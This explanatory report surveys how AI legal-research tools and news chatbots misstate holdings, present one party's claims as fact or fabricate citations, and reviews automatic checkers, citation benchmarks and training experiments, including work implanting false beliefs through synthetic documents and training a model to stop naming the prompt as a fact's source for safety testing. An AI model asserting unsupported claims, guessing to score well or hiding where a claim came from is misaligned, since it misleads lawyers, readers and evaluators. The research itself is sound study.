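Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is either incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support it. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning. Many people use "hallucination" only for invented cases, but this definition also covers answers that link to a real opinion and misdescribe it. A grader who hadn't seen the original labels reached the same verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

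Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% accurate answers and 17% hallucinations. Westlaw's tool was accurate on about 41% of the queries and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over one query in six, but it gave no complete answer to 62%, so nearly half of its complete answers were wrong. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review for lawyers, gives a hallucination rate of 43% for GPT-4, which the researchers ran for comparison.

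The comparison disadvantages GPT-4, which had no database to search and was prompted not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Westlaw's high rate is partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and so had more statements that could be wrong. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult queries, and they don't present 17–33% as the rate a lawyer would see in daily work.

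### Rejected arguments reported as holdings

Magesh and colleagues conclude that the tools can't consistently identify what a case held. They describe four kinds of error, and the table gives one example of each.

| Error | What the tool wrote | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Misread holding | In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court established that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money | The Court held the opposite |
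| Litigant taken for the court | In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court recognised players' full intellectual property in what they made in the game Second Life | The court was describing an announcement by the defendant, Linden |
| Wrong order of authority | *Arturo D.* is good law, and *People v. Lopez* supports it | *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* |
| Fabrication | A paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules makes certain deadlines jurisdictional | The rules contain no such paragraph |

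In four of the ten examples that Magesh and colleagues publish for Westlaw's tool, it reported as law a view that the court had rejected. In *Robers* that view was the losing party's argument, and in the other three cases it was a lower court's ruling. For instance, the trial court in *Chizmar v. Mackie* had ruled on public policy grounds that losses from emotional harm after a misdiagnosis could not be recovered. The Supreme Court of Alaska reversed that ruling, but Westlaw's tool reported it as the Supreme Court's own view.

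Some of the errors about holdings may be errors of attribution, since a model that failed to distinguish between speakers would make this kind of mistake. Four examples are too few to show this, and Magesh and colleagues don't report how many hallucinations were of each kind. But the tools did sometimes miss a speaker whom the opinion names outright. The sentence in *Bragg* begins "Linden announced that it would recognize", which is as plainly attributed as the landlord's claim about letters in Hale's case. In another example, an appeals court rejected a defendant's argument that a federal sentencing statute was unconstitutional, but Westlaw's tool cited the case as having recognised that the statute was unconstitutional.

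Lexis+ AI also made the opposite mistake, presenting a settled point as open. It answered that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively ruled on the standard of causation for certain claims under the Family and Medical Leave Act, and it set out two competing views. But one view came from the court's most recent controlling decision, and the other came from older lower-court rulings, which could not override it. Because the answer reads like careful hedging, a lawyer might trust it more.

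All three tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers to look for the causes of hallucinations. One answer can have several causes. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the hallucinations from Westlaw's tool and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. Better search would therefore reduce hallucinations less in Westlaw's tool than in Lexis+ AI, because Westlaw's tool often retrieved a useful passage but misinterpreted it.

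### The vendors' reply and later tests

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected, in a statement that infoDOCKET reprinted, that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not built for. The company then gave them access to AI-Assisted Research, which it called the right tool for the work. The objection was fair, since Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which is why it left so many queries unanswered. But AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

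Thomson Reuters also wanted people in the industry to help set the benchmarks and definitions. The definition matters because LexisNexis could defend "hallucination-free" citations if the phrase means only that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under that reading, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every proposition would also be free of hallucinations.

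LLRX reports that in July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI compared three newer legal tools (Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of lawyers. The legal tools were accurate on 78% to 81% of the questions, ChatGPT on 80% and the lawyers on 69%. The lawyers' score adds a human comparison, which Magesh and colleagues lacked. But Vals used different questions and did not test Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so its results can't show whether those two have improved.

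LLRX also describes a randomised trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

Magesh and colleagues found that sycophancy contributed to no more than 6% of any legal tool's hallucinations, and that accuracy was highest on the false-premise queries. LLRX misreports this as nearly the reverse, listing sycophancy among their major types of error and writing that the tools often make up support for a user's mistaken proposition.

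### Opinion and fact in answers about the news

News reports, like court judgments, contain many claims made by other people. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, covers the largest audit of how chatbots handle news reports. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, asking each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing.

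One rating question was whether the answer clearly distinguished opinion from fact. The table gives the percentage of answers that had a problem with this. A problem was "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer.

| Assistant | Significant problem | Lesser problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| Perplexity | 6.5 | 17.8 |
| Gemini | 6.1 | 18.1 |
| Copilot | 5.9 | 14.8 |
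| All four | 6.5 | 17.5 |

Some assistants repeated a party's claim as their own. When Radio-Canada asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot took a politician's praise of the alliance from an interview and stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Others attributed a view to the outlet that had only reported it. Gemini wrote that critics of Viktor Orbán, "including SVT", accused him of undermining democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, called the answer deeply troubling.

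The overall rate of 6.5% probably understates the problem for contested subjects, because several of the 30 questions left little room for opinion. One was how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Of the answers to that question, 9% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 40% of answers on whether Orbán is a dictator.

Other features of the audit may have raised the rate. The instruction to use a broadcaster's reporting may have led assistants to name the broadcaster even when it was not the source, as the EBU and BBC suggest in Gemini's case. The raters worked for organisations with a stake in the result, and they rated no answers by human journalists for comparison. Individual broadcasters found significant confusion of opinion and fact in 1% to 17% of answers, and some of that spread probably comes from differences in how strictly their journalists judged.

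The assistants may have improved since. The BBC's programme director, Peter Archer, told Borchardt (2025) that the broadcaster's own earlier audit had also found assistants conflating opinion and fact. Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions daily for ten weeks in 2026. It found many of the answers reliable, and no chatbot repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But several presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an overgeneralisation that researchers had also found in summaries of medical trials.

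Officials who consult the public face a similar task, since a public submission consists entirely of one party's claims. In early 2024 Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, had Meta's Llama 2 summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors gave the model's summaries 47% of the available marks and staff summaries 81%. The trial used only five documents and a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current tools. The overall marks also don't show how often the model repeated a submission's claims as fact.

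### Court cases about misdescribed authority

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026. Vaquill AI, a legal software company, counted 2,184 on 12 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. By 19 October the total was 2,203, and in 933 of these (42%) someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

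The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin records ten fabricated cases in it and seven that the lawyers misrepresented.

The database seldom records a misrepresented case without another kind of error. Of its 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 15 recorded a misrepresented case. Thirteen of those also recorded fabricated material, and another recorded false quotations. The remaining entry, *Ligon v. Meta Platforms*, recorded no other error, and the court gave the litigant only a warning. One likely reason for the overlap is that a judge who can't find one cited case starts to check the others.

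Charlotin's database has no separate categories for dicta, dissents or parties' arguments presented as holdings, so the 933 cases can't be used to count how often each happened. The clearest documented examples are still the ones Magesh and colleagues found by testing the tools.

Courts have penalized lawyers for such errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings. Charlotin lists two fabricated and two misrepresented cases in *Payne v. State*, where the errors involved both a prosecutor and the trial judge. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and suspended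 the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

Only four of the 50 entries from the spring of 2026 name a particular tool, but three of those name a professional product from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. In one of the three, *Hill v. Workday*, a lawyer who had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel cited one fabricated case and misrepresented another. The entry doesn't show what the lawyer had asked CoCounsel to do.

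### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

The number of cases in a database like Charlotin's is the product of three other numbers:

recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share that contain an error × share of those that a court notices and writes about

Nobody knows any of the three, so the total of 2,203 is compatible with very different error rates. To use invented figures, it would fit a million filings if 2% contained an error and courts noticed 11% of those, or ten million filings if 10% contained an error and courts noticed about 0.2% of those.

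For the same reason, the rapid growth of the database doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. Newer models tend to hallucinate less on legal questions, according to LLRX, but more people use them and judges have learned what to look for.

Courts also notice invented cases more easily than misrepresented ones. A quick citation search exposes an invented case, but if a lawyer cited the dictum about text messages in Hale's case as a holding, an opponent or a judge would have to read the opinion to spot the mistake. The 42% share of misrepresented authorities therefore probably underestimates their share of all errors.

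Counts also depend on where people look and what they include. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The Bureau searched published judgments, so it could not find disputes that ended without one. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 UK cases by October 2026, including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

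Even the use of AI is often inferred. In 42 of the 50 entries from the spring of 2026, Charlotin marks it as implied. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes an error on this point in a different list, a tracker of AI incidents run by the firm Axis Intelligence. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied having used generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. The tracker reported the denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved. The denial doesn't rule out AI, so the correct entry would have been that the court left the question open.

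## Whether automatic checkers catch these errors

Researchers who compare models on thousands of summaries can't read them all, so they use programs to score them. Older programs compare wording, and their scores barely change when a summary loses a hedge or drops "the landlord says". A strong language model does much better if researchers ask it directly about attribution and certainty. Even then, it tends to accept a citation just because the cited page is on the right topic.

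### Three kinds of scorer

Two small errors show how the main kinds of scorer work. One changes "The landlord contends notice was late" to "Notice was late", and the other changes "The drug may reduce pain" to "The drug reduces pain".

The best-known similarity score is BERTScore, which compares a summary with its source, or with a summary that a person wrote:

1. A language model converts each word in both texts into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context.
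2. The program pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text.
3. It averages the similarities over the summary's words (precision, *P*) and over the other text's words (recall, *R*), and combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

As an invented example, suppose a word with a counterpart scores 0.95 and a word without one scores 0.60. In the landlord example, *P* is 0.95 and *R* is 0.775, because half of the source's six words have no counterpart, and the combined score is 0.85. In the drug example, only "may" is missing, and the combined score is 0.91. A faithful paraphrase such as "According to the landlord, the tenant missed the deadline" might well score lower than either error, because it shares few words with the source. In a summary of a whole opinion, one missing "may" would hardly change the score.

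In their clinical study of lost hedges, Du and colleagues found that models lost many hedges with a plain prompt and fewer when told to preserve them, yet BERTScores were around 82% in every condition. The 82% is not reassuring, because raw BERTScores for English text tend to fall in a narrow, high range.

An entailment checker judges whether a statement follows from a source. The more careful versions work claim by claim:

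1. A model splits the summary into separate claims.
2. The program finds the passages of the source most relevant to each claim.
3. A second model estimates whether those passages entail the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. The score is the share of claims that the source entails.

The landlord's contention that notice was late doesn't entail that it was, so a good checker should reject the first error. But the checker can go wrong before the third step. From the faithful summary "The landlord contends that notice was late", the first step may extract "notice was late" as a separate claim, which makes the faithful and unfaithful summaries look the same. The second step can also lose the speaker. In the Dutch loan dispute, the sentence about abuse of enforcement authority didn't name a speaker, so a checker that retrieved only that sentence would find full support for a summary that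 stated the borrower's argument as fact.

The checker should also reject a summary that says "reduces" where the source says "may reduce", because the summary's claim is stronger. But it would accept the opposite error, a summary that adds doubt to a firm finding, because if a drug reduces pain, then strictly speaking it may reduce pain.

B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, found another weakness in SummaC, a scorer that compares document sentences with summary sentences in pairs. It consistently scored summaries made of copied sentences higher than rewritten ones, and they concluded that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad summary. A bad summary could also score high, for example by copying a party's argument word for word without saying whose it was. The work dates from 2023, and newer entailment models may favor copied wording less.

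The third kind of scorer is a language model used as a judge. A researcher gives it the source, the summary and a question, and it returns a label or a score. The result depends heavily on the question, as the table shows for a judge that answers perfectly.

| Question | "Notice was late" | "The drug reduces pain" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary contradict the source? | No, so it passes | No, so it passes |
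| Does the source support every statement? | No, so it fails | No, so it fails |
| Does the summary keep each claim's speaker and hedges? | No, the speaker is missing | No, the hedge is missing |

### A judge that counted reports as errors

A checker asked about contradictions can also penalise accurate writing. Rodrigues (2026) withdraws an earlier claim for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

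In the experiment, three language-model agents planned a trip together: a planner, a booking agent and an adviser. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent read what the other two wrote. GPT-4o mini then checked the outputs against six facts and flagged every incompatible statement. The flagged share rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them, which looked as if one agent's mistake was contaminating the others. (A preprint had reported a rise from 0.492 to 0.658 in earlier trials. Rodrigues kept only the judge's summaries from those, so nobody can re-score them.)

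But a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" is pointing out the mistake, not repeating it. Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel each fact, separating wrong values an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The table shows the results for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, as average shares of the facts checked.

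| Measure | No messages | Shared outputs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge's flags | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, any wrong value | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges, asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The last change has a 95% interval from −0.046 to +0.004, so there is no sign that sharing outputs made agents assert more errors. After sharing began, the planner and the adviser attributed the wrong destination to another source in 49 of their 50 outputs and gave the right destination in the other.

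No person has checked these labels, and the comparison includes only ten trials with shared outputs. Later trials, 40 in each condition, gave less clear results. Asserted errors fell by 0.051 when two Claude judges had to agree on them and rose by 0.016 when either judge's label was enough. A small amount of contamination is therefore possible, but far less than the original 0.265. The prompts had also told agents to flag discrepancies, which encourages such reports, but the increase in attributed errors remained when Rodrigues removed those instructions.

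In a small test with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, sharing outputs cut the rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018, while the rate of all mentions rose from 0.345 to 0.573. Someone who used the contradiction score to choose between the two set-ups would have picked the one with more asserted errors.

An automatic checker of legal summaries could make the same mistake. Suppose a court found that a tenant's notice was timely, and a researcher asked the checker to flag anything incompatible with the court's findings. The checker might penalize a summary that accurately reported the landlord's rejected argument, but not one that left the argument out. Having the checker apply Rodrigues's four labels (asserted wrong, attributed, correct or absent) would fix this, and it takes one call per output, the same as the contradiction question.

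### Finding bad citations in briefs

Checking a citation is a practical version of the same task, because the checker has to decide whether an opinion supports what a lawyer wrote about it. *Who Checks the Citations?* introduces LePhantomCite, a test set of 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations. Of these texts, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors into half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a case held. The researchers checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. In total, 1,107 citations contain an error.

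The main detector is an agent that can look up citations in CourtListener (a free database of US opinions), search the web and read opinions. It keeps a record of what it has verified and stops after 30 steps. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with similar tools. The table gives results as percentages for the 390 texts set aside for testing.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
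|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases found | 100 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Mismatched case names found | 100 | 83.8 | 100 |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Misrepresented holdings found | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| All errors found | 84.4 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| Flags that were correct | 40.8 | 76.1 | 16.9 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Without the tools, it found only 58.2% of the errors. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 found 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Some false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database, which lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test. Gemini flagged 66% of these as errors, compared with 25% for GPT-5.

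GPT-5's 83.2% for misrepresented holdings is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the model would do on the errors that matter most here. Many of the test's misrepresentations come from models that had to state a case's holding from its citation and year, so the errors may be obvious. LePhantomCite has no category for a dictum cited as a holding or for a rejected argument cited as the court's view.

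The same team asked eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, to draft legal documents from 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

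These rates exclude real cases that a model misdescribed, so they are a lower bound on citation errors and do not measure misread holdings. All eight models were defaults in the free version of ChatGPT at the time, so Princeton CITP's blog post on the research, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models. It describes their rates as "likely not improving".

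### Checking a claim against the opinion

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The models already had the relevant opinion, so they didn't need to search, and they had to label each claim as supported, refuted or not found in the opinion. The benchmark, PARCEL, is unusually relevant because it scores several kinds of false claim separately.

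One kind of error removes a condition, for example by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". Another attributes the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse. A third is a claim that the court declined to address an argument that the opinion never mentions. In Hale's case, this might be a claim that the judges declined to decide whether a fax is written notice. To reject it, a model has to distinguish between an opinion that doesn't mention a question and one that expressly leaves it open. The table shows the percentage of correct labels for five of the models.

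| Model | All claims | Condition removed | Majority and dissent swapped | Invented refusal to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 | 86 | 93 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95 | 99 | 88 | 82 |
| GLM 4.7 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 95 | 77 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 97 | 93 | 72 |

The seven models averaged 97% on removed conditions, 86% on swapped opinions and 80% on invented refusals. More generally, they accepted as supported 15.4% of the claims that the opinion didn't mention, but only 4.3% of those it contradicted. When the opinion doesn't mention a claim, there is no conflicting passage for the model to find. Models have the same difficulty when the right answer is missing from a list.

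The high scores should be discounted somewhat. A language model, apparently Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the false claims, and Gemini 3 Flash then ranked first. Some labels are also debatable. Demir and Canbaz discuss a claim that an appeal involved leaving the scene of an injury accident. Most models labelled it "supported", but the correct label is "not found" because the opinion gives only the number of the statute that creates this offence. The models did go beyond the text, but a lawyer would read the opinion the same way.

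*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) makes the task harder by keeping the lawyer's sentence and changing the citation, either to another case or to a different page of the same case. The model reads the cited text and decides whether it supports the sentence. On citations from court opinions, the fourteen model configurations caught at least 94.8% of the citations to a randomly chosen case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. GPT-5.4 did better with extended reasoning but still missed 40% of the wrong pages.

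The checkers' results differ partly because some reject citations more readily than others. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but also rejected 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and rejected only 4% of the valid citations. An instruction to verify support on the cited page also raised both the number of errors caught and the number of false alarms. Some apparent misses may be correct, since a neighbouring page can support the same sentence. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

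Verma found that when models missed a wrong page, they had accepted it because it covered the right topic. If the same thing happens with dicta, they would be hard to catch automatically, because a dictum is usually on the same topic as the holding and often on the same page. The court also did write it, so a checker that tests only whether the opinion supports the sentence would be correct to accept it.

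### Questions about certainty and attribution

Some researchers have built scorers that explicitly check for these errors. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write a checklist of 30 questions about summaries, in five groups of six. One group covers certainty, including whether the summary drops words such as "may" and "suggests" and whether it turns a preliminary finding into an established fact. Other questions check whether the summary attributes claims to the right people.

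A judge model scores each summary from 1 to 10 on every question, and the program averages the scores within each group. A small neural network, trained on English summaries that people had labelled, then uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful.

"The drug reduces pain" should do badly on at least six of the questions. The questions cover "Notice was late" less well. Most of the attribution questions check for claims credited to the wrong person, but this summary credits its claim to nobody. Only the question about whether the summary mirrors the source's attribution of claims clearly applies. Its score is averaged with five others, so a low score might not change the verdict. No question covers whether the summary settles something that the source left open.

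The researchers compared the verdicts with people's labels using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful texts accepted and the share of unfaithful texts rejected. Guessing would give 50%. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the checklist reached 74.9% on news summaries in eight languages other than English, compared with 70.1% for a single direct question. The checklist's accuracy ranged from 64.7% in Amharic to 85.5% in Spanish. On answers drawn from retrieved documents in four languages, the checklist reached 81.6% and the direct question 76.7%.

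Those gains depend on the judge. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the checklist averaged only about 0.3 points higher than the direct question on the news summaries. The labels record only whether a text is faithful overall, so they can't show whether the judge's answers about certainty or attribution match people's. For certainty, the best evidence is still Belem and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.4 mini with human judges.

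### What the main benchmarks score

General benchmarks of faithfulness mostly give one verdict per text. FACTS Grounding, which Google researchers released in December 2024, uses several language models to judge whether a long answer is fully grounded in the document supplied. The software company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements, as judged by a program trained for the purpose. In their original forms, neither scores attribution, strength or open questions separately. Both could penalise "Notice was late" as unsupported, but the rankings don't show how often a model made that error or how often the scorer missed it.

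The more specialised benchmarks cover parts of the problem.

| Benchmark | Who made the claim | How strong it is | What the source left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| mFACE and MEMERAG, used by Sheth, Jonke and colleagues | Part of one overall label | Part of one overall label | Part of one overall label |
| LePhantomCite | No separate score | No separate score | No separate score |
| *Possible or Definite?* | Not scored | Five levels of certainty | Only diagnoses that a clinician left unresolved |
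| PARCEL | Majority and dissent only | Removed conditions | Invented refusals to decide |

ConflictScore covers a separate problem, disagreement between documents.

PARCEL comes closest to covering all three columns, but it tests only one kind of error about open questions. A model loses marks if it accepts a claim that a court declined to decide something the court never mentioned. PARCEL has no category for the more tempting error of accepting a claim that a court ruled on a point it expressly declined to decide. Demir and Canbaz could add one with their existing method, by finding the passages in which the New York judges reserve a question and having a model rewrite each as a holding.

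## Training experiments

Training can cause these errors as well as reduce them. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess, and a model can learn a claim as fact from documents that repeatedly call it false. But a few hundred labelled examples are often enough to teach a small model one way of classifying court opinions, and rewarding models for abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers, though it also reduces the number of right ones. Most of these remedies train a model to judge how likely it is to be right, rather than to report what a source left open.

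### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers compare models, and versions of the same model, by their benchmark scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most of these scores encourage guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

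Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to penalise errors accordingly. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Since 1 − *t* is positive, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a wrong answer loses 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is +0.5, so it should answer. Under plain accuracy scoring, it should answer in both cases.

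Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested these incentives on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores with and without this safeguard. In the last two columns, the model lost one point for a wrong answer, and the prompt included the score for abstaining.

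| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score | Penalised score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models when judging only by accuracy, but adopt it for all four when penalising errors. The safeguard also raised every score when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, so the penalty itself matters more here than whether the models know about it. Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

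This experiment shows which version of a model each scoring rule favours, but it didn't involve training any models. Whether the result explains how models behave depends on how much weight developers give to the scores, which is probably a lot.

The argument is about questions that a model can't answer, so it applies only indirectly to questions that a source leaves open. If a test asks whether Hale's judges accepted unopened emails, "the court did not decide" is the right answer, and an accuracy score can reward it like any other correct answer. But if the answer key offers only yes and no, or the grader treats "the court did not decide" as "I don't know", a model would score higher on average by inventing a ruling. An error penalty would make inventing one less rewarding, but the correct answer would still earn no more credit than "I don't know".

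### Learning a claim that the documents reject

Developers also fine-tune models on documents to give them new knowledge. *Negation Neglect* (2026) reports that this can make models believe a claim even when the documents reject it. Fine-tuning on documents that repeatedly called a claim false raised belief in it from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without these warnings, belief rose to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase. Yet models interpreted the documents with warnings correctly when given them in the prompt.

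A plausible explanation is that a model uses a document differently in a prompt than in fine-tuning. When it reads the document in a prompt, it can connect the warning with the claim. Fine-tuning of this kind adjusts the model's parameters to better predict the document's words, and the model can learn to predict the words of a false claim with or without a warning nearby.

Earlier work found that fine-tuning on documents changes a model more deeply than prompting does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model used the claim in related tasks and usually kept defending it when a second model argued against it for four turns.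 A model given the claim only in its prompt often gave way. Fine-tuning worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity.

Training can also remove a model's habit of saying where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this on purpose in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, because some safety tests work only if a model accepts a false description of its situation. Before training, when Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the prompt was the source. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned it on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, putting each fact before a document that took it for granted.

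The researchers tested the model on false facts it had not seen in training and counted how often it acted on them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A further stage of training, which rewarded the model for using the fact and never naming its source, made it cite the prompt even less on several other kinds of question. However, the model more often continued to attribute facts to the prompt when they concerned events after its knowledge cutoff.

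This is the wrong reward for training a model to summarize faithfully. A model trained this way might repeat the landlord's remark about letters as fact, without saying who made it. The experiment used only small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and documents written to assert their claims. But it shows that training a model to attribute one set of claims less often can also make it attribute other claims less often.

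The training documents were not ordinary judgments, so applying these results to court opinions takes some inference. Opinions set out many arguments that they go on to reject. If repeated warnings that a claim is false have so little effect, a neutral phrase such as "the landlord says" may work no better, and a rejection thirty paragraphs later may work less well. A law firm that fine-tuned a model on its collection of judgments could then end up with a model that treats the losing side's arguments as true.

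The risk probably depends on how often a claim is repeated. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents per claim, whereas an allegation about one tenant's email appears in one judgment and perhaps an appeal. An argument that landlords raise and lose in hundreds of cases is repeated far more often. Errors would also appear mainly when the model answers from memory. Models read the rejected claims correctly in context, so putting the opinion in the prompt is safer than relying on what a model absorbed from it in training.

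### Training on lawyers' labels

The possible remedies reward different things, and only some of them concern the source.

| Training | What it rewards | What the model learns to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Giving an opinion the same label as an expert | The source |
| Abstention | Answering only when the answer is likely to be right | Its own chance of being right |
| Confidence reports | Stating an accurate probability | Its own chance of being right |
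| Staying with the text | Giving an answer that the supplied text supports | The source, though not necessarily who made the claim |
| Hedge words | Matching words such as "probably" to its confidence | Its own chance of being right |

The most direct method is training a model on labelled examples. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) built 260 classification tasks from two databases in which researchers had coded decisions of the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts. One task is to determine whether the Supreme Court overruled one of its own precedents. Under the task's instructions, stating that a precedent is "no longer good law" counts as overruling it, but merely distinguishing it does not. Other tasks are to identify how the court disposed of the case or what the lower court had decided.

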